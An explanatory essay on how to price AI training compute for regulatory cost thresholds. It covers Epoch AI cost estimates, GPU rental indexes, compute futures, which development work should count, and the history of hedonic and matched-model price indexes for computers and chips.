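Cottier and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, used two methods to estimate the cost of the final training run for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The simpler method multiplies chip-hours by a historical cloud price. The other charges each run for the value that the hardware loses during it, plus energy:

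hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

The factor 0.32 corresponds to a loss of value of about 28% a year, an estimate based on the long-run improvement in GPUs' performance per dollar. The calculation includes the expected price fall from the user-cost formula but leaves out interest and wear. It also leaves out the cost of hours when a chip sits idle between jobs. For a $30,000 chip, the result is $1.10 an hour.

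The cloud method's cost estimates were about twice as high on average as the ownership method's. Cottier and colleagues attribute this to developers usually owning their hardware or having private rental agreements, and they recommend the ownership method wherever the data allow it. The ownership method also leaves out interest and idle time, which probably explains part of the gap. The two methods gave similar growth rates, with costs rising since 2016 by 2.5-fold a year under the cloud method and 2.4-fold under the ownership method.

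*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the cost of owning a chip should equal its rent in a competitive market, but that NVIDIA's dominance means the market is not competitive. A regulator can use either ownership costs or rental prices to track how costs change from year to year. Neither is accurate enough to determine whether a training run cost more or less than $100 million, unless its cost was far from that threshold.

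The cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, depends heavily on how cost is defined. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost $40 million. Adding the hardware cost of experiments and other development work brings the total to about $90 million. Buying the cluster would have cost $800 million, but OpenAI could keep using the machines afterwards. Of the three figures, only the purchase price exceeds the $100 million threshold in the California and New York bills.

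Epoch has continued to add models to its database. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the most expensive run in it up to July 2026 and shows that the cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after adjusting for inflation. That suggests a cost of around $400 million that has about doubled each year, somewhat slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth that led Cottier and colleagues to predict a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so it may have missed a more expensive one.

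AI companies spend far more on compute as a whole than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went on the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, with that spending growing fourfold a year.

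### Commercial price indexes

Several companies now publish indexes of GPU prices. SemiAnalysis has two for the H100. For its one-year contract index, it surveys more than 100 providers and buyers each month, reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and checks the answers against actual transactions. Its composite index is an hourly weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, combined with the contract survey. According to the SemiAnalysis methodology, hyperscalers get more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, and each provider supplies at most one price an hour. The two indexes have moved very differently:

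| H100, price per hour | Composite index | One-year contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint of the contract range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell 1%. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and image and video generators, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive and delayed some data centres. Before the rise, most observers had expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

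Over the two years, the composite fell by 52% and the midpoint of the contract range by 16%. An agency that had tied a $100 million threshold to the rent of an H100 would have cut it to $48 million using the composite or $84 million using the contract midpoint, so a $60 million training run would have been covered only under the composite. Applying a fixed discount to the composite would not have solved the problem, because the composite was about twice the contract price in early 2024 but only 19% above it by March 2026.

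CF Benchmarks, a British index company, takes a different approach in its *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that its oversight body has yet to approve. The index excludes hyperscalers and uses only on-demand prices from a panel of 15 providers. It weights every listing equally but caps each provider at 25% of the total, so a marketplace with 60 of 100 listings would count for a quarter of the index. The weights don't reflect how many chip-hours customers buy.

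CF Benchmarks also drops a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted value, and readmits it once its price is within 30% of the other providers' median. This keeps typing errors out of the index. But on-demand prices tend to stay flat and then jump, so the rule could temporarily exclude a real increase.

Even indexes for the same chip can disagree. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide, compares the H100 index from the data company Silicon Data with one from a competitor, Ornn. By late May 2026, Silicon Data's index had risen gently to $2.64, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then fallen sharply to $2.63. Clark's 10^26 operations cost $111 million at Ornn's peak and $92 million at the late-May price.

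The B200's rental price was even more volatile. The investor Tunguz reported that it rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A 16-bit run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation would have cost $71 million at the first price and $153 million at the second. Because the California and New York bills used prices at the start of training, a six-week delay could have pushed a developer over their cost threshold.

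### Compute futures

A futures market could give regulators a public price that an exchange has a legal duty to protect from manipulation. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced two contracts based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes. Each contract represents one chip rented for a month, or 730 hours according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Both would settle in cash. The same paper describes a rival plan from Nodal Exchange and the index provider Compute Desk.

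CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October but would not have CFTC approval by then (The Information, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Its chief executive, Terrence Duffy, was still hoping for approval in late October (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By the end of that month the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for comment (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Duffy had complained about the long review in August, when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). Kalshi's contracts cover the A100, H200 and B200 and settle on Ornn's index.

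The CFTC's main worry is that a provider could manipulate an index by changing its own posted price or by moving chips onto or off a marketplace that the index samples. Legal thresholds would create a similar incentive. Google trains large models and posts prices for the chips it trains them on, so it would have some influence over whether a test based on posted prices covered its own models. Cutting prices to avoid coverage would lose Google revenue, which limits the danger, and an index that draws on many providers would limit it further.

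Futures would not make the underlying rents more representative of large developers' costs. Smalera (2026) argues in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different* that the best-known AI companies moved off the short-term market years ago by signing long contracts.

### Which work counts

To work out the cost of a model from a price per operation, a regulator also has to decide which operations to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for making that decision. The first is to count everything the developer spends on the project, including runs it abandons, synthetic data it generates and any larger "teacher" model it trains in order to distil a smaller one. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That sum left out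 the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which the developer partly distilled V3.

They would allow two exemptions. A developer need not count models and data that others have released for free, partly because their cost may be unknown. This exemption would not cover anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-trained model, finish training it, and leave out the cost of the earlier training. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, if the developer can show that the work does not make the model more capable.

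The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, takes a narrower view. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum proposed in a 2024 brief to count only end-to-end training. That would leave out abandoned branches and recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation to avoid storing the result. Casper and colleagues regard these exclusions as loopholes. Erben and colleagues partly support the Forum's position, and would also leave out discarded experiments. The Forum's approach is easier to apply, because a failed experiment may inform several later models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. The European rules fall between the two positions.

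Take a hypothetical project with a main run of 7 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning add 1.5 × 10^25, synthetic data 1 × 10^25, abandoned runs 2 × 10^25 and a teacher model 3 × 10^25. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the totals are:

| What the rule counts | Operations | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main run only | 7.0 × 10^25 | $70 million |
| Plus reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, as in SB 53 | 8.5 × 10^25 | $85 million |
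| Plus synthetic data, as in the AI Act's recitals | 9.5 × 10^25 | $95 million |
| Plus abandoned runs and the teacher model, as Casper and colleagues propose | 14.5 × 10^25 | $145 million |

The project exceeds 10^26 operations or $100 million only under the last rule. The proportions are invented but not extreme. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute in total as the final run alone.

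Developers will not always have exact figures, so Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, as long as the developer itemises them in a report that a regulator can audit. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company's model knows what it paid but not how many operations the model used, so it may have to estimate the operations from the price. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a bill of $10 million would imply 10^25 operations, although the true number is probably lower because the bill includes the seller's profit.

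Casper and colleagues exclude buying hardware from their definition of development, which rules out counting the full $800 million for a cluster like GPT-4's. But they do not specify whether a developer should price the use of its own chips at market rent, user cost or the depreciation in its accounts. They also propose updating thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, which would require a steadier price than the B200's in spring 2026.

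Their remaining principle is that cost and compute should trigger a law independently, so that a developer cannot escape by keeping one of them low. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required a run to exceed both thresholds. Under an either-or rule with the same numbers, a run would be covered if

F > min(10^26, $100 million / p)

At the November 2026 on-demand H100 price of $1.36 per 10^18 operations, the law would apply from about 7.4 × 10^25 operations. At the reserved B300 price of $0.77, a run would not reach the dollar threshold until 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so the law would apply from the operations threshold of 10^26 instead. An error in the price could still bring smaller runs under the law, but cheaper chips could not raise the cutoff above 10^26 operations.

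## How statisticians separate price change from quality change

An H100 rented in 2024 and a B300 rented in 2026 are different products, so the gap between their rents mixes a change in price with a change in quality. Statistical agencies have had the same problem with computers for decades. To separate the two, they can track prices only for products that stay the same, subtract the producer's cost of an improvement from the price change, or use market prices to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic.

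### Following the same product

A matched-model index compares each product's price only with the price of the identical product in the previous period. If an H100 rents for $3.00 one year and $2.70 the next on the same terms, its price has fallen by 10%, and statisticians don't have to judge the chip's quality.

Tracking the prices of matched products works badly when products change quickly. Jack Triplett described two errors in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (January 1986). When a better technology arrives, sellers of the old one either cut its price or withdraw it. If they withdraw it, the index follows the old model at its old price until it disappears and omits what buyers saved by switching. The second error comes from matching products that are not quite identical. Two H100 rentals with different network links are a current example. Stricter matching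 rules prevent some false matches, but they also force statisticians to discard more products, which makes the first error worse.

### Subtracting the value of an improvement

When a producer replaces one product with another, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the American producer and consumer price indexes, can ask how much the improvement added to the cost of production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) gives the example of a manufacturer that replaces a plain steel nail at $1.25 with a galvanised one at $2.00. The price has risen by 60%, but the manufacturer reports that galvanising adds $0.50 to the cost of each nail. The BLS subtracts that sum before comparing the prices:

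($2.00 − $0.50) / $1.25 = 1.20

The pure price rise is therefore 20%, and the rest of the increase pays for better resistance to rust.

Adjusting a price for quality by subtracting the cost of the improvement requires a producer that knows this cost and is willing to disclose it. The method also works better for simple products like nails than for chips. If a new manufacturing process doubles a chip's speed but adds only 10% to its cost, subtracting that 10% leaves out most of what the buyer gains.

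When producers cannot supply a figure, the BLS can estimate one from the prices of other models. For desktop computers, it collected 2,022 prices and specifications from manufacturers' websites and found that each extra gigabyte of memory added $25.77 to the price. Suppose a manufacturer raises a computer's memory from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes and keeps the price at $1,000. The extra memory is worth $38.66, so the BLS records a price fall of about 3.9%. Without such an estimate, it would have assumed that the computer's price had moved in line with the prices of the other items in the index.

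### Hedonic regression

The $25.77 comes from a hedonic regression, a statistical equation that relates the prices of many models to their characteristics. Triplett compared the problem to a shop that sells groceries only in pre-filled carts, each with a single price. A customer who recorded the contents and prices of enough carts could work out the price of each item. A computer or chip is likewise a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, sold at a single price.

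A regression can also produce a price index directly, if the statistician combines the data from two or more periods and adds a variable for time. A common form is

ln p = a + Σ b ln z + d_t + error

Here p is the price of one model in one period, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a sets the general price level in the first period. Each z is a characteristic, such as speed or memory, and its coefficient b is the percentage by which the price rises when that characteristic increases by 1%. The symbol Σ sums these terms over all the characteristics. The error is the part of a model's price that the listed characteristics do not explain.

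The remaining term, d_t, takes the same value for every model sold in period t and is zero in the first period. Economists call it a time dummy. Consider two models with identical characteristics, one sold in the first period and the other in period t. Leaving errors aside, a and the b terms are the same for both and cancel when one price equation is subtracted from the other, so

ln(p_t / p_0) = d_t, and therefore p_t / p_0 = exp(d_t)

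The ratio exp(d_t) is the quality-adjusted price index. If d_t is −0.10, the index is 0.905, a fall of 9.5%. For small changes, d_t is close to the percentage change, but for large ones the difference matters.

The result depends on choosing characteristics that buyers value. Triplett describes an analysis of refrigerators in which the number of ice-cube trays was among the best predictors of price. The regression valued a tray at far more than it cost to buy separately, because better refrigerators tended to come with more trays. A manufacturer could have added trays and produced a false improvement in measured quality.

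### One price list, three answers

An invented market shows how far the methods can disagree. Speed is the only characteristic of a chip in this market, and the price list is as follows:

| Speed of chip | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.00 | Withdrawn |
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.80, no buyers |
| 4 | Not yet available | $2.00 |
| 8 | Not yet available | $3.60 |

The matched-model index shows no change. Only the speed-2 chip appears in both years, with a listed price of $1.80 each time. The new chips have no earlier price to match, so the index excludes them, even though they are the only chips anyone buys in year 2.

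A hedonic regression on the chips that sell shows a 38% fall in price. In both years, doubling the speed multiplies the price by 1.8, so b is ln 1.8 / ln 2, or 0.848. Speed 4 is two doublings from speed 1, so a speed-4 chip at year-1 prices would have cost $1.00 × 1.8 × 1.8 = $3.24. It sells for $2.00 in year 2, which is 0.617 times that price. The time dummy is the natural log of this ratio, −0.482, which someone might misread as a fall of 48%.

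The price per unit of speed falls by 50%, from $1.00 and $0.90 in year 1 to $0.50 and $0.45 in year 2. This calculation is equivalent to setting b at 1, which treats a chip with twice the speed as twice the product. Buyers in this market value speed less than that, since they pay only 1.8 times as much for a chip that is twice as fast.

A $100 million threshold held constant in quality-adjusted terms would stay at $100 million under the matched-model index but fall to $62 million under the hedonic index and $50 million under the price per unit of speed. Only the last would cover a $55 million training run. A regulator who wants the threshold to keep matching the same number of operations should use the price per operation, because the law already uses operations as its measure of quality. The hedonic index suits a regulator who wants to know how much cheaper computing has become for buyers.

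The $1.80 listing with no buyers can also distort the regression. If the statistician includes it and gives all five prices equal weight, the estimate of b drops to 0.57 and the quality-adjusted price falls by only 3%. Weighting each chip by its sales removes the problem, because the old chip then gets a weight of zero. Posted GPU rents can cause a similar distortion because they can lag behind the market.

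### Filling in missing prices

Hedonic imputation uses the regression to estimate what a product would have cost in a period when nobody sold it. The statistician fits a separate equation to each period, so the value of speed or memory can change over time. A time-dummy regression holds those values constant across the periods it combines.

In the chip example, the year-1 equation gives prices of $3.24 for speed 4 and $5.83 for speed 8. One of each would have cost $9.07 in year 1 and costs $5.60 in year 2, a fall of 38%. This matches the time-dummy result exactly because b is the same in both years, which is rare in real data. The year-2 equation gives a price of $1.11 for the old speed-2 chip, which explains why no one buys it at $1.80. The imputed year-1 prices assume that the equation holds for chips faster than speed 2, though none were on sale that year. A regression on AI chips would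 often have to extrapolate in the same way, because a new generation tends to be faster than anything sold before it.

Statisticians differ on how many prices to replace with estimates. Single imputation fills in only the missing price. Double imputation also replaces the observed price of the product that has entered or left the market, so it compares two estimates. Full imputation uses estimates for every product, including those on sale in both periods. Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues prefer full imputation in *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (2021), partly because the other methods treat errors for continuing products differently from errors for new and departing ones.

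Statisticians also allow for qualities missing from the data. If a product sells for more than its listed characteristics predict, buyers may be paying for an unlisted quality, such as a chip's better software support. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore include each product's earlier prediction error when they estimate how its price changes. In American retail data for 2014 to 2018, this lowered measured inflation by 2.9 percentage points a year for memory cards and 2.5 for headphones, compared with a matched-model index. The ordinary time-dummy method made no consistent difference.

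### Weights and chaining

An index that covers several products also needs weights, so that a widely used chip counts for more than a rarely used one. A Laspeyres index takes the quantities bought in the earlier period and compares what they cost at the old and new prices. A Paasche index does the same with the quantities bought in the later period. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product.

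Suppose chips A and B both rent for $2 an hour, and developers use 10 million hours of each. The rent for A then falls to $1, and developers increase their use of A to 30 million hours, while B's rent and use stay the same.

| Index | Calculation | Price change | $100 million threshold becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laspeyres | $30 million / $40 million | −25% | $75 million |
| Paasche | $50 million / $80 million | −37.5% | $62.5 million |
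| Fisher | √(0.75 × 0.625) | −32% | $68 million |

The Laspeyres index shows a smaller fall because it does not account for the shift towards the cheaper chip. The Paasche index assumes developers had always used three times as much of A as of B. Economists often favour the Fisher index, which closely approximates the change in the cost of living when price changes are small. But it needs quantities from both periods, and how much compute developers rent is mostly secret.

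When a price index covers many years, few products stay on sale from the first period to the last. Statisticians therefore calculate an index for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiply the results, a method called chaining. If prices fall by 20% in one year and 10% in the next, the chained index is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Chaining can produce errors when prices fluctuate. Suppose that, a month later, A returns to $2 and developers go back to using 10 million hours of it, so every price is back where it began. The Laspeyres index for the first month was 0.75, but for the second it is $80 million / $50 million = 1.6, because it gives A the large weight it had while it was cheap. The chained index is therefore 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, a 20% rise when the true change is zero. A chained Fisher index returns to exactly 1 in this example, although it can also drift when quantities respond with a delay.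 Drift is a real risk for compute, given how sharply the B200's rent moved in spring 2026. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) reduces drift by chaining once a year instead of once a month. Hedonic estimates make this possible because they can supply a price for a product that has left the market.

### Laptops and clothes

Price measures also differ in real markets, as they did in the invented one. *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and colleagues, 2026) examines sales of notebook computers in the United States from 2017 to 2020. The average price that buyers paid rose by 2.0% a year, but a matched-model Laspeyres index fell by 6.6% a year, because individual models got cheaper while buyers moved to better ones. Three indexes that also adjusted for the quality of new and departing models fell by 9.1% to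 11.0% a year.

Quality adjustment sometimes makes a price index fall more slowly. Bajari and colleagues used a language model and an image-recognition model to turn Amazon's descriptions and photographs of clothes into numerical characteristics, then estimated hedonic prices from them. Their hedonic Fisher index fell by 0.98% a year from 2013 to 2017, while the matched Fisher index fell by 3.12%. Matching probably exaggerated the decline because it followed each garment as the seller marked it down but did not compare it with the full-priced garment that replaced it. An index that follows an ageing chip could have the same bias when newer chips are expensive.

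### The computer index of the 1980s

Andrew Court, an economist at General Motors, introduced the term "hedonic" in a 1939 study of car prices. Zvi Griliches revived the hedonic method in the early 1960s, again with cars, and Gregory Chow applied it to computers in 1967. Chow found that the quality-adjusted prices of mainframes fell by 21% a year from 1960 to 1965.

Later estimates were similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites Triplett's estimate that mainframe prices fell 27% a year from 1953 to 1972, and Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport's estimate of 28% a year for personal computers. It also cites Robert Gordon's estimate of 22% for 1951 to 1984, but Gordon's *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* gives 19.8% in its abstract. The two figures are probably the same result, because Gordon's index falls from 147,692 to 100 over 33 years, which is 19.8% a year when compounded and 22.1%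 as a difference in logarithms. An updating rule written into law would have to specify which calculation to use.

Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis treated computer prices as constant in the American national accounts. It dropped that assumption with help from IBM, which had offered its own research after seeing the agency's early work. Rosanne Cole and five colleagues at IBM described the method in the same January 1986 issue as Triplett's article. They estimated separate regressions for processors, disk drives, printers and displays, using annual data for 1972 to 1984.

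The processor sample contained 67 models from IBM and three manufacturers of compatible machines. Cole and colleagues described each model by two characteristics, its memory capacity and its speed in millions of instructions per second on a typical mix of jobs. They rejected the speed of a single instruction, such as addition, because it poorly predicted how fast a machine did real work. They restricted the sample to compatible machines because a million instructions on one design might accomplish more than a million on another. Peak FLOP/s has a similar weakness as a measure of AI chips.

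In the preferred regression, the coefficient was 0.78 for speed and 0.22 for memory. A processor with twice the speed and the same memory therefore cost about 72% more, and one with twice the speed and twice the memory cost twice as much. Between 1972 and 1984, the implied price of one million instructions per second fell from $1.9 million to $220,000, and the implied price of a megabyte of memory fell from $501,000 to $25,000.

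For disk drives, the characteristics were capacity and the speed of data transfer. For printers they were speed, resolution and the number of fonts, and for displays they were screen capacity, resolution, colours and programmable keys. In all four cases, prices fell much faster in the hedonic indexes than in the matched-model index:

| Equipment, 1972–84 | Matched-model index, change per year | Hedonic indexes, change per year |
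| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | −8.5% | −17.6% to −19.2% |
| Disk drives | −6.9% | −12.6% to −16.9% |
| Printers | −3.5% | −10.4% to −15.5% |
| Displays | −1.3% | −7.3% to −7.7% |

The ranges reflect three ways of using the regressions. One relied on time dummies, and another calculated an index from the prices of the characteristics. The third, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted and called a composite index, used the observed prices of matched models where possible and imputed prices for the rest. The results of the three differed far less from each other than from those of matching alone. Over the 12 years, the matched-model index for processors fell by 66% and the composite by 91%. The matched-model index would have lowered a $100 million threshold to $34 million, and the composite would have lowered it to $9 million.

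The gap opened mainly when new technology arrived. The matched-model index left out the switch from magnetic memory to semiconductors and the big improvements in semiconductors between 1978 and 1980. In 1983 and 1984, when no new processor technology appeared, all four indexes moved roughly together.

Cole and colleagues also found that old and new technologies sold side by side at different quality-adjusted prices. In 1975, processors built with the previous generation of memory chips cost 69% more than those with the latest generation, after adjustment for speed and capacity. The older processors then became cheaper until they matched the new ones or left the market. A matched-model index relies on the assumption that this price adjustment happens at once. The IBM data suggest that it took more than a year, but these were list prices, and dealers may have discounted old processors more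 than new ones.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' combined price index for computers fell from 617.3 in 1969 to 68.5 in 1984, or about 14% a year (*Survey of Current Business*, March 1986). The new index was the main reason the agency lowered its estimate of American inflation between 1982 and 1985 from 4.1% to 3.8% a year.

To check IBM's results, the agency ran a similar regression on 187 processors from 17 manufacturers. The coefficient for speed was almost the same, at 0.76, but the one for memory was 0.12 instead of 0.22. The agency considered the results similar enough to treat IBM's sample as representative. It acknowledged that the index left out personal computers and small disk drives and covered only about 44% of the value of shipments in 1984.

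The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which had started its own hedonic research in 1987, followed with an experimental producer price index for computers (BLS 1990). It used hedonic adjustment for personal computers in the consumer price index from January 1998 until September 2003, according to *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment*. By then, economists had raised objections to the method.

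### A test on cloud computing

In February 2023 the BLS published a test of time-dummy regressions on cloud computing, the product whose average market price SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act relied on. In its producer price index, the BLS assumes that the price of a new cloud service changed by the average for similar services, which can hide an improvement. In November 2017 Amazon announced servers that performed 14% better than the previous generation at the same price, equivalent to a price cut of about 12%. If other providers' prices stayed the same, the BLS method would record no price change.

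The test covered hourly list prices at Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019. Each regression combined two neighbouring quarters. The quality variables included memory, storage, whether the storage was solid-state and whether the service came with Windows. For Amazon, the BLS could add the number of virtual processors and the company's own performance score. Microsoft and Google published no such score, so the BLS also tried the processor's clock speed, power rating and cache (a small store of fast memory). To choose among the variables, it tested how well each combination predicted prices that it had held back from the regression.

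The regressions explained more than 93% of the variation in prices but showed little change over time. Amazon's quality-adjusted prices moved in only two of the eight pairs of quarters, the two in which it had added or withdrawn services. Regressions using Amazon's performance score estimated a fall of 2.9% and a rise of 6.9%. Replacing the score with clock speed and the other technical details gave a fall of 3.5% and a rise of 7.3%. The BLS took the similarity as evidence that technical details could replace the score, which was useful because Amazon had stopped publishing it by 2021.

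None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Some coefficients also had implausible signs, such as a lower price for a better performance score. For Microsoft in late 2018, the estimated price rise was 0.5% when the regression used the processor's base clock speed and 4.5% when it used the faster speed the chip can reach for short periods. Google changed neither its products nor its prices until the final quarter, when a change in clock speed made almost no difference to the estimate.

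A regression can therefore explain well why one cloud service costs more than another and still leave it uncertain whether prices have fallen. List prices that stay fixed for months add to the uncertainty, and the variables the BLS tested describe general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators. The BLS concluded that hedonic models could work for cloud services but left open whether to use them in the producer price index. It is unclear whether it has since adopted them.

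## The dispute over quality adjustment

The argument over quality adjustment reached Congress in 1995, when Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told senators that the consumer price index overstated inflation by perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. The government uses that index to raise Social Security payments and adjust tax brackets. As Hulten (2002) recounts in *Price Hedonics*, a corrected index offered politicians a way to cut the deficit without voting on taxes or benefits. If an index moved a compute threshold, a statistician's choice of method would likewise change which developers have legal duties.

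### The Boskin Commission and the Schultze panel

Congress set up a commission under the economist Michael Boskin to estimate the error in the Consumer Price Index. Its report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. The commission attributed 0.612 points of this to better and newer products whose benefits the index did not capture. Its largest estimate of this bias was for appliances and electronics, at 5.6% a year for 1994 to 1996.

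An error of 1.1 points a year would matter much less for a compute threshold than the choice of chip price. A similar overstatement in California's index would have left SB 1047's indexed $100 million figure about 11% too high after ten years, whereas the rental price of a B200 more than doubled in six weeks.

Critics thought that the commission had concluded too much from too little evidence. It relied on a study of a new breakfast cereal to value the greater variety of fruit and vegetables in shops. The economists Brent Moulton and Karin Moses argued that the commission had overstated the growth in apartment sizes by perhaps a factor of three, though they accepted that its evidence on electronics was the best it had. An essay in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists suspected the BLS was already overstating improvements in quality rather than understating them. The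 commission's former members mostly stood by their view. After the BLS had made seven changes to its methods, four former members still put the remaining overstatement at 0.73 to 0.9 points, according to GAO's *Update of Boskin Commission's Estimate of Bias* (2000).

The BLS expanded its use of hedonic regression and asked for outside advice, which came from a National Research Council panel led by the economist Charles Schultze in *At What Price?* (2002). The panel considered hedonic methods the most promising way to adjust for quality, but it wanted the BLS to study them further before using them more widely in the official index. Economic theory gives little guidance on which characteristics to include or what form the equation should take, so analysts must use judgment. For example, the BLS had left video memory out of an early regression for personal computers because its estimated value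 was implausibly high, and researchers had dropped stereo sound from a regression for televisions because it seemed to lower the price.

The panel also found little support for the common suspicion that hedonic adjustment always pushes an index down. In BLS trials, the index for video equipment other than televisions fell by 11.5% a year with hedonic adjustment for video recorders and by 13.2% without it. For audio products, the figures were 6.0% and 7.4%. The older methods had already been removing quality change from these prices, sometimes more than hedonic adjustment did. Personal computers were the main exception, with hedonic adjustment lowering their index by 6.5% in 1998.

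### What producers charge and what users gain

A matched-model index leaves out products that are no longer sold, and these tend to be the ones that newer products have made obsolete. In *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, Pakes (2003) found that about 85% of the personal computers on sale in one year were gone by the next. He also found that from 1995 to 1999 the matched-model indexes hardly moved, while the hedonic index fell by 15% to 19% a year.

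Pakes also worked out what a hedonic index implies about buyers' cost of living. Suppose someone paid $2,000 for a computer last year, and the regression predicts that one with the same characteristics would cost $1,640 now. If the buyer's income fell by $360, they could still afford the same computer and the same other purchases. They would be at least as well off as before, and better off if they preferred a newer model. The cost of maintaining their standard of living has therefore fallen by at least $360, or 18% of the computer's price. This holds only if the old computer, or one at least as good, is still available at the predicted price.

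The 18% is thus a minimum, and Pakes warned that the true gain could be much larger. Someone who would have paid $5,000 for a portable computer and buys one for $2,000 gains $3,000, but a hedonic index leaves out that gain. Some economists would count such gains as a fall in price. The National Research Council advised against this, partly because its panel doubted that anyone could estimate the gains reliably.

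The relevant index for a dollar threshold tracks what producers charge, because the law measures what a developer spends. An index of what users gain would also depend on how much developers value the models they train, which price lists don't show. Pakes's 18% minimum applies to buyers' welfare, so the price of an operation may have fallen by less.

Users can also gain less than a hedonic index implies. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* (Feenstra and Knittel, 2009) argues that people buy more memory and speed than current software can use because they expect more demanding software during the computer's life. The price they pay for the extra hardware therefore overstates its present usefulness. Feenstra and Knittel combined monthly price regressions for 1997 to 2001 with records of every personal computer bought by the University of California, Davis. Until 2000,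 an index built with BLS methods generally fell faster than the price of the computing services buyers received. By the end of 2001, the two roughly agreed.

This is good evidence that a hedonic index can fall faster than users' gains justify for a few years, though it comes from one university. As Feenstra and Knittel note, Benkard and Bajari (2003) argue in *Hedonic Price Indexes with Unobserved Product Characteristics, and Application to PC's* that a hedonic index can instead fall too slowly when characteristics are missing from the data. AI chips may have the problem that Feenstra and Knittel describe. A developer that does not yet train in the shortest number format a chip supports gains less than an index based on that format implies.

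### Intel's price list

The sharpest disagreement was over microprocessors, the main chips in ordinary computers. The BLS producer price index for them fell by an average of 38% a year from 2000 to 2009, but by only 4% a year from 2010 to 2014. The decline slowed partly because Intel, the dominant manufacturer, began cutting the posted prices of fewer of its existing chips. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that Intel cut the price of every desktop chip from 2000 and 2001 within a year of its introduction, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced after 2009.

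Suppose an old chip costs $300 and Intel brings out one that is 30% faster at the same price. If Intel cuts the old chip's list price to $230, a matched-model index falls by 23%. If Intel leaves it at $300, the index does not move, although $300 buys the same faster chip in both cases. An unchanged list price may mean that Intel decided to earn more from its older chips, or that it kept cutting their prices through private discounts. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Intel does not publish what customers pay for each chip.

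Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic regression that measured a chip's quality only by its score on a standard set of benchmark tasks from SPEC, a non-profit organisation. They used only each chip's first four quarterly prices, which they considered more likely than later ones to be what customers paid. From 2009 to 2013 their index fell by 42% a year, while the producer price index fell by 6%.

They had another reason to doubt the official figure. The average posted price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of a slowdown at the end, even though the new chips were better. Performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013 on a SPEC score that accounts for multiple cores (the separate processors within a chip). Together, the two figures imply that the price per unit of performance fell by very roughly 31% a year.

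Economists at the BLS then repeated the regression with similar data and estimated a fall of 45% a year. The result changed a lot when they used other measures of quality. The last column of the table applies each rate to a $100 million threshold over four years.

| Method, 2009–13 | Price change per year | Threshold after four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched-model producer price index | −6% | $78 million |
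| BLS regression, two SPEC scores and seven technical characteristics | −9% | $69 million |
| BLS regression, multi-core score only | −30% | $24 million |
| Byrne and colleagues, single-core score only | −42% | $11 million |

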